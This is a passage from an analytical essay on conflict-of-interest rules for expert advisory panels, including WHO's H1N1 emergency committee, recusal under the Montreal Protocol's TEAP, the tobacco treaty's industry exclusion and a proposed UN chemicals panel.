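All three had declared these ties in other publications, and they later said that the WHO required declarations from experts who attended its meetings. The WHO left the ties out of the guidelines, and it is unclear whether it told governments about them privately. Steven Miles, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, argued that declarations elsewhere did not excuse the omission, because health officials in countries such as Thailand or Nepal might not have access to the journals. A ministry deciding whether to buy a stockpile was therefore unlikely to learn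 about Hayden's work for Roche, though it had good reason to want to know.

### A committee without names

On 25 April 2009, WHO Director-General Margaret Chan convened an emergency committee on a new H1N1 influenza virus spreading in Mexico and the United States. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), which contains the findings of a later review, gives the fullest account of the committee's work. The committee met nine times before Chan ended the emergency on 10 August 2010. On 11 June 2009, WHO raised its alert to Phase 6, the level for a pandemic, which activated some of the contracts that governments had signed in advance with vaccine makers. *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma* (Sukkar, 2010) cites a bank's estimate that vaccine profits for 2009 were between $7 billion and $10 billion.

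The WHO did not reveal who sat on the committee until it had finished its work. The WHO normally kept members' names secret in this way, but many expert committees met for only a day, and this one served for more than 15 months. Chan said the secrecy protected the members' integrity and independence. The committee's chair, John Mackenzie, strongly agreed. He had worked with the WHO during the SARS outbreak and remembered the pressure that drug companies, makers of diagnostic tests and governments had put on experts.

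Firms cannot easily lobby people they cannot identify, which is a serious argument for keeping the names of the emergency committee's members secret. But the WHO was already publishing the names of its standing group of vaccine advisers, with summaries of their interests, even though vaccine makers had strong reason to lobby them too. Secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to notice if a committee member had an undeclared contract.

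Criticism of the WHO's response began to appear in the media in July 2009, with some commentators accusing it of rushing to Phase 6 to enrich the pharmaceutical industry. The WHO first answered that charge on 3 December, almost five months later.

On 3 June 2010, the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, published a joint investigation. They reported the ties of the three experts who wrote the 2004 guidelines and attacked the secrecy around the emergency committee. The next day, a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly approved a report in which the British politician Paul Flynn called the pandemic response an "unjustified scare". Engeler (2010) noted in *WHO*, a report for the Associated Press, that the journalists had offered no direct evidence that the ties influenced the guidelines. Chan replied that commercial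 interests had not entered her decisions "for one second".

### What the members had declared

The WHO published the names and interests on the day it declared the pandemic over. Some accounts, including Sukkar's, say the committee had 16 members rather than 15 because they count an adviser. KEI, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, reproduces the original list of 15 members and one adviser in *WHO releases names of experts and advisor to the Emergency Committee*. One of the 15 left after the fifth meeting and another joined at the sixth, so no more than 14 served at once.

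Six of these 16 people had declared an interest. The details below come from WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*.

| Expert | Workplace | Source of the interest | Who received the money or held the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nancy Cox | US public health agency | International federation of drug makers | Her research unit |
| Arnold Monto | University of Michigan | GSK, Novartis, Roche, Baxter, Sanofi | Monto, under $10,000 per consultancy; his unit also had a Sanofi Pasteur grant |
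| Claude Thibeault | Independent consultant | International airline association | Thibeault, as its medical adviser |
| John Wood | UK public laboratory | Sanofi Pasteur, CSL, Novartis, Powdermed, drug makers' federation | His research unit |
| Maria Zambon | UK public health agency | Vaccine makers including Sanofi, Novartis, CSL, Baxter and GSK | Her agency, for work in her laboratory |
| Neil Ferguson (adviser) | Imperial College London | Roche, Novartis, GSK | Ferguson, until 2007; under $7,000 that year |

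Four of the 15 members had ties to the pharmaceutical industry, as did the adviser. Only Monto and Ferguson reported personal payments from drug companies, and Ferguson's had stopped two years before the pandemic. For Cox, Wood and Zambon, the money supported work at the public institutions that employed them.

Monto's case was less clear-cut, because he declared current as well as past consultancies. The $10,000 limit applied to each consultancy, so five could have paid him almost $50,000 in total. The WHO stated that none of the six people's interests justified even partial exclusion, but gave no reasons. It added that it had disclosed the interests within the committee, so the secretariat and the other members knew about them before the public did.

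Critics paid much less attention to the airline tie, although many of the committee's formal recommendations concerned travel. Airlines would welcome the advice, given from 27 April 2009, not to close borders or restrict international travel. The tie was therefore arguably as relevant to the committee's work as a payment from a vaccine maker. This does not make the advice suspect, since the International Health Regulations discourage needless restrictions on traffic.

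All five experts worked for universities or public bodies, so names and job titles alone would not have revealed any of the ties to drug companies. Publishing the experts' interests also seems to have made the record more complete. The list that KEI copied in 2010 named only Roche and GSK as Ferguson's former clients. The WHO later added Novartis, explaining that he had sent more information after the list appeared.

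Flynn still objected to the timing of the disclosure. In the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *WHO swine flu advisors declare links to drug companies*, he said the public had a right to know "from the outset" who was recommending such a step and what ties they had to companies that might profit from it.

### The Fineberg review

A review committee under Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, examined the WHO's response and reported in 2011. Engeler noted that critics feared a whitewash because many of the committee's 29 members also advised the WHO or worked for governments. Mackenzie and another member of the emergency committee had to resign from the review committee during the review. The reviewers heard witnesses in public, published their declarations of interest and had unrestricted access to the WHO's internal documents.

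The reviewers found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, the WHO's advice or decisions. The WHO had delayed declaring Phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading in communities in several regions. Mackenzie told the reviewers that in May 2009 several governments had made "quite an impassioned plea" not to move to Phase 6 without good evidence of such spread. The clearest outside pressure in the record was therefore against the declaration that vaccine makers stood to gain from, and it came from governments, so a form about drug company fees would not have revealed it.

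The reviewers also emailed the emergency committee's members. Eight of the 15 replied, as did one adviser. None of them had noticed pressure from third parties, and none suggested that Phase 6 had come too early. Seven members did not reply, which limits what these answers can prove. The nine respondents split five to four in favour of the WHO naming members.

The reviewers were much more critical of the procedures. They concluded that the WHO had no sufficiently robust, systematic and open way to handle conflicts of interest, and had not dealt with the committee's potential conflicts in time. Keeping the members' names secret had fed the suspicion that the WHO had something to hide. They also criticised Chan for consulting only the chair, vice-chair and rapporteur before the move from Phase 4 to Phase 5, which left little of the protection that a carefully balanced committee offers.

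The reviewers recommended that the WHO publish members' names, backgrounds and relevant relationships when it proposes to appoint them. All members would then serve a probationary period during which the public could comment. The WHO should also set clear standards for excluding people and for making exceptions, and appoint an ethics officer. The reviewers accepted that the committee's discussions should stay confidential, but argued that this made openness about appointments more important. They were right, because outsiders who cannot hear the discussions can check little except who took part. According to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*, the World Health Assembly urged countries to support all 15 of the review's recommendations.

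### Would other experts have advised the same?

The WHO's defenders argued that the ties made no difference because any competent expert would have given the same advice. Michael Osterholm, who directs the University of Minnesota centre that publishes CIDRAP News, said that only a small group of researchers had specialised in antivirals for influenza and that it was no surprise some had worked with drug companies. He said leaving them out would "exclude the universe of expertise". He told Engeler that everything in the 2004 guidelines was based on the best science available.

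Some evidence supports this. The BMJ named only three of the 22 scientists who worked on the guidelines, although that does not prove that the other 19 had no ties. The advice to consider securing a supply of antivirals was also fairly cautious. Planners were worried about H5N1 bird flu, which had killed about 60 per cent of the people with confirmed infections.

The argument is stronger for the declaration of a pandemic in 2009. The WHO's official definition depended only on how far a virus had spread, so by June the experts had little room for judgment. They also had alarming evidence of its severity. Of 899 patients in a study of Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill, and 41 per cent of those died.

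It is weaker for the drugs. Experts without ties would have had to rely on much the same published trials, and the BMJ had been unable to obtain the manufacturers' data on oseltamivir and its main rival, zanamivir. If the evidence was incomplete, independent experts could have given the same advice and been wrong for the same reason. Osterholm's argument also supports consulting Hayden, but not keeping quiet about his work for Roche. Osterholm supported disclosure, and the WHO could have mentioned Roche in the guidelines without losing any of Hayden's knowledge.

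### The WHO's practice today

WHO now names the members of an emergency committee while they are still serving. Members can come from the organisation's other advisory panels as well as the standing roster, according to WHO's *IHR Expert Roster*. In a briefing, WHO (2023) stated that it assesses conflicts of interest for each meeting. Repeating the assessment makes sense because a committee may last a year or more, and a member can sign a new contract between meetings. In online guidance in 2024, WHO said it publishes members' names, job titles and any other information that could amount to a potential conflict.

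WHO's *Poliovirus IHR Emergency Committee* gives an example in which several of the polio committee's members declared that they chaired or belonged to regional commissions that certify the eradication of the disease. WHO published these non-financial interests and stated, in the same wording it used in 2010, that they did not require partial or total exclusion. It again did not explain which interests would have required exclusion.

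WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024* lists 16 members and an adviser, with their posts. The adviser's job title shows that he works for the International Vaccine Institute. A job title would not reveal a private consultancy like Monto's, so the summaries of interests matter more than the names.

Amendments to the International Health Regulations that took effect in September 2025 created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". Their first big test was an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda in May 2026. Tedros told reporters that he had declared an international emergency after consulting the two countries' health ministers but before convening a committee, which no Director-General had done before (WHO, 2026). The committee met two days later and agreed with him. Its members' interests therefore could not have affected the declaration, but they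 remained relevant to the recommendations that followed.

The Ebola committee also shows how little time there is for public scrutiny in an emergency. WHO's *First meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2026), issued on the day of the meeting, directed reporters to a web page for details of the committee. WHO has since published the report of the second meeting, held on 18 August, in *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

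The WHO can take longer with its standing groups. Before the second term of its advisory group on the origins of new pathogens, it published the names and affiliations of the people it had selected. In its *Public notice of proposed second term members of Scientific Advisory Group* (2026), the WHO invited comments on the two newcomers until 11 May and promised to keep the comments confidential. The Fineberg review called for something similar for emergency committees. The WHO could invite comments on the experts on its roster before an outbreak begins, then ask only for updates when it convenes an emergency committee.

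### Experiments on disclosure

Disclosure helps only if people who learn of an interest use the information well. In a well-known experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), they did not. Students estimated the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate answers. Each received a suggested figure from another student, the adviser, who had examined the jars up close.

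Advisers who earned more when their estimators were accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when their estimators guessed too high suggested about $20 if the conflict was secret and about $24 if it was disclosed to the estimators, so disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough. They did worse than those who did not know, while their advisers earned more.

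The researchers suggested two reasons. An adviser who expects the listener to discount her figure may raise it to compensate, and she may also feel freer to exaggerate once the listener has been warned. The first reason also applies in the model of biased advice, but in the model the panel knows exactly how much to subtract. In the experiment, disclosure raised the advisers' figures by about $4, so estimators had to subtract that much more to be no worse off than before.

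Members of a technical panel are better placed than governments to allow for a colleague's declared interests, because they can check her claims and will deal with her again. Governments that read the panel's report often cannot check a phase-out date. If its author declares that she consults for a producer, they still do not know how many years to subtract.

*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which people typically chose between two lotteries after an adviser had recommended the worse one. When the adviser disclosed that she would gain if they took her advice, they trusted it less but felt more pressure to follow it, because they now knew that refusing would deny her the money. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

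Panel members do not usually feel that they owe a colleague's employer a favour, so this effect may be weaker among them. But they may hesitate to imply that the colleague is biased, and the H1N1 committee's procedure gave members little opportunity to judge privately. Mackenzie generally called on them in alphabetical order during a conference call, and they reached their conclusions by consensus. The experiments suggest two easy precautions: the secretariat, rather than the expert, should announce her interests, and members should write down their own views before the discussion.

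The most encouraging result comes from *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), which reports three real-money experiments in which advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Under both mandatory and voluntary disclosure, advisers were more likely to turn the conflict down so that they could report having none. The advisers in the coin experiment had no such choice, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

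On a real panel, this effect depends on how easily an expert can give up the tie. Monto could have declined a consultancy worth less than $10,000 if he had known that the WHO would publish it. Zambon could not have stopped her agency's contract work for vaccine makers as easily, and a chemist employed by a refrigerant company would have to leave her job. Experts can also keep the contract and turn down the panel, so the WHO might have lost some of the advisers it most wanted.

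## Recusal and its limits

An expert employed by a refrigerant company cannot remove her main conflict of interest without leaving her job, but she can recuse herself from the work it affects and stay on the panel for everything else. The parties to the Montreal Protocol took 16 years to write full recusal rules for the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) and its committees. They argued about conflicts most openly in 2004, during a dispute over a fumigant.

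### The quarrel over methyl bromide

Methyl bromide, which farmers and millers use to kill pests in soil and flour mills, damages the ozone layer. The parties agreed to phase it out but allowed exemptions for "critical" uses. To get one, a country had to show that users had no technically and economically feasible alternative and determine that losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market. The first exemptions were for 2005.

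TEAP's methyl bromide committee judged each request, and TEAP reviewed the results before the parties decided. A lot of money was at stake. At a congressional hearing in March 2005, Representative Tim Holden cited an official estimate that a complete phase-out could cost American producers and consumers $400 million to $450 million a year (House Committee on Agriculture, *Review the Methyl Bromide Critical Use Exemption Process Under the Montreal Protocol*, 2005).

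UNEP's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004) lists the committee's 39 members as of June 2004. Twenty-one worked for government research institutes, regulators or an aid agency. Eight were consultants, five came from universities and two came from United Nations agencies. Only two worked for fumigation companies, and one worked for a Japanese fumigation association that UNEP classed as non-governmental. The fumigation industry held few seats directly, though the list does not identify the consultants' clients.

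Governments were much better represented, including governments that wanted exemptions. Five members worked for the US Environmental Protection Agency or the US Department of Agriculture. A State Department official told the hearing that these two agencies had worked out the American requests for exemptions.

Frank Lucas, who chaired the hearing, said the process had so far not been credible or, perhaps, fair, and suspected European countries of wanting to "stack the deck against us". Holden complained that "a handful of individuals" decided American requests without accountability, transparency or any appeal, and that some of the other countries competed with American farmers. Neither man's opening statement accused a particular committee member of a conflict of interest. According to the anti-pesticide group PANNA, American officials at the parties' meeting in Prague in November 2004 had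 called the committee's conclusions "arbitrary", while an environmental lawyer there praised the committee for standing its ground.

UNEP openly listed committee member Chris Watson as a fumigator from Igrox. CorpWatch's *Assorted and Sundry Barons*, an undated list of businesses and lobby groups with an interest in methyl bromide, also names him as the fumigation company's representative. Critics of the fumigation industry could point to this tie, but it does not show how he acted on any request.

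The results do not suggest that the committee was determined to hurt American farmers. By the State Department's figures, the parties approved more than 90 per cent of the US request for 2005. They approved 73 per cent of the request for 2006 and provisionally accepted the rest. The 2005 exemption was about 37 per cent of 1991 American consumption, although PANNA reported that actual use had fallen to 30 per cent of that level by 2002.

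Outsiders cannot tell from approval rates whether a member's tie affected a recommendation. The members' conflict-of-interest forms might have helped, but the committee's co-chairs kept them.

### A form for every request

In March 2004, in UNEP's *Decision Ex.I/5*, the parties ordered a review of the committee that would include its conflict-of-interest forms. In the next agenda item, they asked for some members with "practical and first-hand experience", particularly of replacing methyl bromide. People with that experience were also likely to have worked for someone with a stake in the committee's conclusions.

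The committee's own form dealt with each application separately. A member wrote down the number of any application in which she had an interest and picked one of 13 codes to describe the interest. The codes ranged from working for the applicant on the exemption to living in the country that had applied, which she did not need to declare. The co-chairs checked the code and decided whether she should leave the room, stay but speak only to answer technical questions, or take a full part.

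One code covered people who worked for the authority that had forwarded the request but had no other connection with it. Poland's objection, recorded in UNEP's *Status of discussions on the issues before the ad hoc working group* (2004), shows that they could participate fully. Poland and Australia wanted them to speak only when asked. The United States, the world's largest user of methyl bromide, proposed the same limit for anyone working for an interest that an exemption could harm. That would have suited its growers, but it also proposed the limit for members who advised their governments on the negotiations, which might have restricted some of its own officials.

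Canada wanted the parties to decide whether to suspend a member with a conflict. This would have spared the member's colleagues from having to decide, but it would have given the decision to governments whose own requests were at stake. It would also have been slow, because the parties usually met in November. If a conflict arose in the spring, they would not have considered it until after the committee had finished that year's recommendations.

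In Prague, the parties postponed the question of conflicts of interest. UNEP's *Annex I*, which they adopted there, instead required the committee to cite evidence when it recommended a cut, reconsider the case if the country sent more information, and submit its standard assumptions to the parties for approval every year. These changes addressed much of Holden's complaint about transparency and appeals four months before he made it. They may also have protected applicants better than a stricter conflict-of-interest form would have, because a bad assumption harms a grower whether or not the person who made it had a conflict.

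### From self-restraint to a vote

The code of conduct that the parties adopted in 1996 required members of TEAP and its committees to disclose each year any business or financial interests in ozone-depleting substances or their alternatives that might call their objectivity into question. They also had to disclose any company funding for their participation. Members were responsible for applying these rules to themselves, and the code contained no procedure for recusing anyone.

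The parties filled part of this gap in 2006 with UNEP's *Decision XVIII/19*, which added government interests to the list. An interest counted as a conflict only if it "would influence the expert's work", so someone had to predict its effect. A member who was likely to have a conflict could ask a co-chair for advice, or withdraw partly or completely. Co-chairs could ask the member to step back, but the decision gave them no power to require it. If a co-chair had the conflict, the case went to the president of the Meeting of the Parties.

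In 2011, under Decision XXIII/10, the parties told TEAP to revise its draft guidelines on recusal and to take account of similar rules elsewhere. The panel was drafting rules for its own members, but governments reviewed the text in Bangkok the following July. UNEP's *Draft decision on the terms of reference, code of conduct and disclosure* (2012) shows in square brackets what the governments had not yet settled. They disagreed, for example, about whether to mention "professional" and "political" interests, and the final definition omits both terms.

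The parties also weakened one safeguard. An outside mediator was the normal next step in the Bangkok draft if talks with a member broke down, but under the final text TEAP "could request" a mediator and does not have to.

They adopted the guidelines later in 2012 in Decision XXIV/8. As published by the Ozone Secretariat, the procedure works as follows:

1. Each member declares her interests every year, along with the source of any funding for her participation, and reports any material change within 30 days. She may withhold some confidential information, but must then stay out of related topics.
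2. If a possible conflict comes up, she and the co-chairs try to resolve it by talking. They can consult an advisory body made up of the co-chairs of the parties' working group and the president of the bureau of the Meeting of the Parties. Members can also go to this body for advice at any time, in confidence.
3. If the talks reach an impasse, TEAP may ask the head of the Secretariat to choose a mediator with no current tie to the people or the issue.
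4. If that fails too, TEAP votes on whether to recuse her from a defined area of work. She takes no part in the discussion or the vote.

TEAP can recuse a member only if three-fourths of the other members agree. On a panel of 20, that means at least 15 of the other 19, so five members can block a recusal by voting no. They can probably also block it by staying away, because the rule refers to a majority of TEAP rather than of those present.

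TEAP needs fewer votes to dismiss a member than to recuse one. Dismissal takes two-thirds of the panel, or 14 of 20 members. The parties may have set the bar for recusal higher because a dismissed member can appeal to the next Meeting of the Parties, while the guidelines provide no such appeal against recusal.

The rules are simpler for an ordinary committee member, because the co-chairs of her committee can recuse her themselves. If she appeals, the guidelines appear to require three-fourths of TEAP to uphold the recusal.

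There are three grades of recusal. Under the strictest, the member takes no part in discussions or decisions about the area in question. A milder grade lets her join the discussion but not the decision. This is less restrictive than the middle option on the old methyl bromide form, under which a member could speak only when asked a technical question. TEAP can also exclude her "in any other manner deemed appropriate", for instance by limiting her to written comments on a draft.

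Even a fully recused member may answer questions if the panel or committee asks her to. For example, members can send a propellant maker's chemist out of the room, call her back to explain why a batch of inhalers failed a test, and then decide without her.

### Reading a declaration

The methyl bromide committee is much smaller now, but it was still judging requests in May 2024, when it published TEAP's *MBTOC Interim CUN Recommendations* (2024). UNEP's *Methyl Bromide TOC Members* contains 2025 declarations by the committee's 15 members. One member, A. T. Gonzalez of the Philippines, is president of a pest management company that fumigates tobacco products and grain. He discloses this in his declaration and adds that UNEP funds his participation.

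Two later questions on the form cover interests, one about finances and the other about employment, consultancies and directorships. Gonzalez answered "NO" to both. He did not hide his job, which he had just described, and he may have thought these questions concerned other interests. But anyone who checked only those answers would conclude that he had no commercial tie. He also did not state whether his company uses methyl bromide, whether he owns part of it, or which matters he would recuse himself from. Another member left all six headings for interests blank, although he had earlier mentioned start-ups based on his research. The Secretariat could have sent both forms back.

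Other members give more detail. In a declaration signed in January 2026 and published in UNEP's *TEAP Co-chairs*, lung specialist Ashley Woodcock disclosed that the inhaler maker GlaxoSmithKline had paid him a fee in September 2025 for taking part in an education session on "Green inhalers". UNEP publishes only one declaration for each co-chair there, so readers cannot tell whether he had reported the fee earlier or whether a single fee counts as a material change.

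None of the methyl bromide committee's 15 declarations mentions a recusal, but the form has no question about recusals. TEAP's older annual reports are the best place to look for one. The 2006 decision required these reports to describe briefly each conflict that had arisen or was likely, the matter it concerned and how it was resolved. In 2012, the parties replaced that text with guidelines that gave TEAP a formal power to recuse its members but dropped the reporting requirement. The guidelines also keep the advisory body's advice confidential. Restoring the requirement would take little work, and governments could then see whether the procedure was working.

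### When many members share a conflict

Recusal works best when members have conflicts of interest over different things. If all five American officials had recused themselves from the American request in 2004, 34 members could still have judged it, and the five could have judged the other requests.

Recusal works badly when one question affects many members. Nearly half the members that UNEP lists for TEAP's medical and chemicals committee have ties to affected businesses. If they all withdrew from a question about inhaler propellants, the committee would lose most of the people who had tried to make the new propellants work. Mass recusal is also unlikely, because the co-chairs decide first on recusals and most of them have such ties.

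If a conflicted member sits on TEAP itself, five colleagues with the same interest can block a recusal. They don't need to coordinate, because each has reason to avoid a precedent that could later be used against them.

### Colleagues as judges

Members may also hesitate to vote against someone they know well. Of the 39 people on the methyl bromide committee in 2004, 21 had served for at least five years, 11 of them for ten or more. TEAP's members also see one another often, and anyone who votes to recuse a colleague may later need that colleague's agreement on a report.

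The three-fourths rule makes this hesitation matter more. Suppose each of the 19 colleagues decides independently, with the same chance of voting for recusal. The chance that the motion passes is then:

| Chance that each colleague votes yes | Passes with three-fourths (15 votes) | Would pass with a simple majority (10 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 96 per cent | Over 99 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 67 per cent | Over 99 per cent |
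| 70 per cent | 28 per cent | 97 per cent |
| 40 per cent | Under 1 per cent | 19 per cent |

Colleagues influence one another's votes, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they show how a little reluctance to vote for recusal can protect a member with an obvious conflict. If each colleague's chance of voting yes falls from 90 to 70 per cent, most recusals that would have passed will fail.

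The last row shows the case for the three-fourths rule. Suppose the member has no real conflict, but her views are unpopular and each colleague has a 40 per cent chance of voting to remove her. A simple majority would remove her about one time in five, and a three-fourths majority almost never would. The FDA's one-sided use of "intellectual conflicts" shows why this protection is worth having. If removal were easy on a committee full of producers, the member most at risk might be an engineer who says that a substitute works.

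Most cases should be settled before a vote, but the threshold affects those talks too, because a member who doubts that her co-chairs can get 15 votes has little reason to accept a compromise. It would probably be better to let a few outsiders with no stake in the subject decide these cases, and to allow an appeal. The existing advisory body is small enough for this, but it only gives advice, and its members hold office in the parties' own meetings, where governments may care a great deal about the outcome.

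### Influence before the decision

TEAP and its committees write their reports by consensus, so a member may have most of her influence while they are still discussing and drafting the text. A member recused only from the decision can still argue her case until the others are ready to agree.

A recused member may also have helped set the assumptions behind the decision. Suppose a member of the methyl bromide committee recuses herself from her own country's request to use the chemical on strawberry fields. If she had already persuaded the committee that growers need five years to switch to an alternative, that figure would still affect the request. A recusal limited to one request would not prevent this. The parties must approve standard assumptions each year, which gives them a chance to correct the figure if someone notices the problem.

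Members have 30 days to report a new interest, which leaves another gap. The methyl bromide committee's meetings in 2003 and early 2004 lasted between three and six days, so a member could sign a consulting contract on Monday, attend a whole meeting that week and declare the contract afterwards without breaking the rule. The co-chairs could close this gap by asking about new interests at the start of every meeting.

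### Losing the person who knows

Sometimes the member with the conflict is also the one whose expertise the committee most needs. Adam Chattaway, who co-chairs TEAP's fire suppression committee, is a chief engineer at Collins Aerospace. According to his declaration in UNEP's *TEAP Replenishment Task Force (Decision XXXVII/6) Members*, the company makes fire suppression systems for aircraft and helps to fund his work for TEAP. He has also researched halons and their replacements for more than 35 years. His employer has an obvious interest in what governments do about halon in aircraft, but if the committee excluded him from the subject, it would lose his knowledge of it.

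The model of biased advice gives a rough estimate of how much recusal can reduce a panel's accuracy. If the panel has no other source and refuses to hear an expert who wants one extra year, its typical error more than doubles.

Letting a recused member answer questions reduces this loss, but only if her colleagues know what to ask. If they have never heard of a failed trial, they may not think to ask about it, and she is not supposed to raise it herself. A friendly colleague can also ask a question that invites her to repeat her whole argument.

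Before recusing her, a committee could reduce both problems by asking her for a written account of everything relevant she knows, including results that don't help her employer. The other members could then question her, record her answers and draft the text after she has left. They would still miss any ideas she might have worked out with them during the drafting. This matters most for unsolved problems, where her main contribution might have been a solution she had not thought of when she wrote her account.

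## Excluding a whole industry

Recusal requires somebody to judge each expert, and it fails when too few members remain to do the work. A panel that admits nobody from the regulated industry avoids these individual judgments and can plan in advance to have enough members. However, it loses the industry experts who would have helped as well as those who would have done harm.

Suppose 100 people from an industry apply to join a panel, and 90 of them would do more harm through loyalty to their employers than good through their knowledge. Reviewers who examine each applicant reject two-thirds of the 90 and nobody else. They admit 30 harmful experts and 10 useful ones, so a ban on the whole industry is better unless a useful expert does over three times as much good as a harmful one does damage. If only 30 of the 100 are harmful and the reviewers again catch two-thirds, they admit 10 harmful experts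 and 70 useful ones. A ban then makes sense only if a harmful expert does over seven times as much damage as a useful one does good.

People who argue for a ban usually believe that harmful experts are numerous or that reviewers are bad at spotting them, though nobody can count these experts in advance. A ban is also predictable and takes little work, since the panel does not have to study anyone's finances. The panel must still decide who belongs to the industry, which is easy with a cigarette company's chemist but much harder with a professor who has a company grant.

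### The tobacco rule

The best-known rule against a whole industry is in the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty in force since 2005. Article 5.3 requires the parties to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law. The article does not mention expert panels. The parties adopted more detailed guidelines in 2008, based on the premise that a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" exists between the industry's interests and public health policy.

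Under the guidelines, governments should deal with tobacco companies only as far as is strictly necessary to regulate them, and should do so openly. They should refuse the industry's help in drafting tobacco laws. They should also exclude its employees, and anyone working for an entity that furthers its interests, from the committees and advisory groups that set tobacco policy and from their delegations to the treaty's meetings. The same rules apply to state-owned tobacco companies. A company chemist is excluded even if she is honest and her work is unrelated to the question under discussion.

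Article 10 of the convention requires the parties to make manufacturers disclose the contents and emissions of their products to government authorities. Governments can therefore get this information without giving the companies a seat on technical panels.

Two arguments support the tobacco rule. The first is that the industry's interests conflict with tobacco policy, because cigarettes harm people who use them as intended and successful policy reduces sales. The second is the industry's conduct, including the decades it spent distorting research on secondhand smoke. The guidelines' premise is the first argument, but much of the distrust behind it comes from the industry's conduct.

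### Industries whose products people need

Critics of wider bans object that the premise does not fit an industry whose products have accepted uses. Hospitals, water companies and farmers all depend on chemicals. Even the Stockholm Convention, which aims to eliminate or restrict some of the most persistent toxic chemicals, lets countries use DDT against mosquitoes that carry malaria. Such treaties try to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones, and companies may have an interest in a use being either allowed or restricted. Makers of CFC substitutes, for example, wanted CFCs phased out quickly.

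The objection is sound for the chemical industry as a whole but weaker for a single substance. A company that earns most of its money from one chemical has as much to lose from a ban on it as a cigarette maker has from falling sales. This is a good reason to exclude the company's employees from decisions on that chemical, but not to exclude every industrial chemist from every decision.

The premise can be disputed for tobacco too. Cigarette companies now sell e-cigarettes and heated tobacco, and claim that these products help smokers who would not otherwise quit. If the claim were true, the companies' interests and public health would partly overlap. Governments have little reason to trust these companies' word, but that reply relies more on the industry's past conduct than on its present interests.

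The WHO itself has extended the ban very little. Its 2016 framework for dealing with outside organisations rules out engagement with the tobacco and arms industries. The WHO weighs the risks of working with other companies, including drug and food companies, case by case.

### Members and observers under the Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention's Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee shows how a chemicals body can limit industry's role without excluding industry altogether. The committee reviews chemicals that parties have proposed for control and recommends whether to add them to the treaty. Its 31 members are experts designated by governments. The parties adopted conflict-of-interest rules for committee members at the parties' first meeting, in 2005. Members must declare their interests, and whether they have a conflict depends on their individual circumstances.

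Negotiators of the Rotterdam Convention, a related treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, had already noted in 2000 that their interim review committee might need conflict-of-interest procedures to protect it, according to a convention document. They asked their secretariat to collect the rules and forms on conflicts, disclosure and recusal used by scientific bodies under other conventions.

Trade associations and campaign groups attend the Stockholm committee's meetings as observers. They can speak, comment on drafts between meetings and submit information on a chemical's hazards, uses and substitutes. Only the members decide, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus. Company scientists can therefore tell the committee why a substitute failed without voting on whether the old chemical should stay in use.

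This arrangement achieves much of what a ban would, mainly because governments choose the members. But a government may want to protect a domestic producer. The official it designates might own no shares and take no company money, and so have little to declare.

### The call for strict rules on chemicals

The main current dispute about excluding an industry is over the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution, a counterpart to the IPCC. The United Nations Environment Assembly called for such a panel in 2022. According to Geneva Environment Network's *Procedures for Addressing Conflicts of Interest* (2023), the assembly asked negotiators to ensure that the panel could address potential conflicts of interest and "safeguard commercially sensitive information". The second request implies that companies will share information with the panel, so governments did not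 use the tobacco model as their starting point.

During the negotiations, Schäffer and colleagues argued in *Conflicts of Interest in the Assessment of Chemicals, Waste, and Pollution* (2023) that the panel could succeed only if governments protected it from conflicts of interest. In the Green Science Policy Institute's press release *Scientists flag conflicts of interest ahead of UN plastic and chemical talks* (2023), Andreas Schäffer compared the chemical industry with the tobacco industry and called giving polluters a say "the epitome of the fox guarding the henhouse".

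The group's case rests on the industry's conduct. It counts more than two dozen tactics that companies and their allies have used against inconvenient science. A policy brief by four of the researchers, Stockholm University's *Conflicts of Interest in the Assessment of Chemicals, Waste and Pollution* (2023), gives six examples:

- exaggerating the flaws of studies;
- discrediting or threatening scientists;
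- publishing misinformation, for instance through consulting companies;
- hiding who paid for research;
- selecting data, or designing studies to fail; and
- lobbying so heavily that officials hear little else.

Companies can do all of this from outside a panel. Banning their employees would remove some well-placed advocates, but a manufacturer could still pay a consultancy to attack a study that the panel relies on. The press release also says that industry representatives made misleading claims in the 2022 negotiations on a plastics treaty. Those representatives were addressing negotiators, so the episode is only indirect evidence of how company scientists would behave when writing an assessment.

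The brief's proposals are milder than the comparison with tobacco suggests. Experts with a conflict of interest would stay out of the panel's decisions and core work but could contribute as observers. Independent auditors would check whether the panel followed its rules and whether its reports were impartial.

The brief also defines a conflict narrowly: an individual has one only if they could make "a direct and material gain" from a particular scientific result. A chemist on a fixed salary could argue, as she could at the IPCC, that she would gain nothing from the report, whatever it concludes. The proposal would exclude the whole industry only if reviewers treated a job in it as a conflict in itself. Schäffer's remarks suggest he would want them to, but the definition does not require it.

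The main argument for admitting company experts is their knowledge. As the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) notes, producers privately hold much of the safety data on chemicals, and by some estimates more than 350,000 chemicals are on the market. Industry can also point to the IPCC, whose major reports have had authors from fossil fuel companies.

### What the draft policy says about company employees

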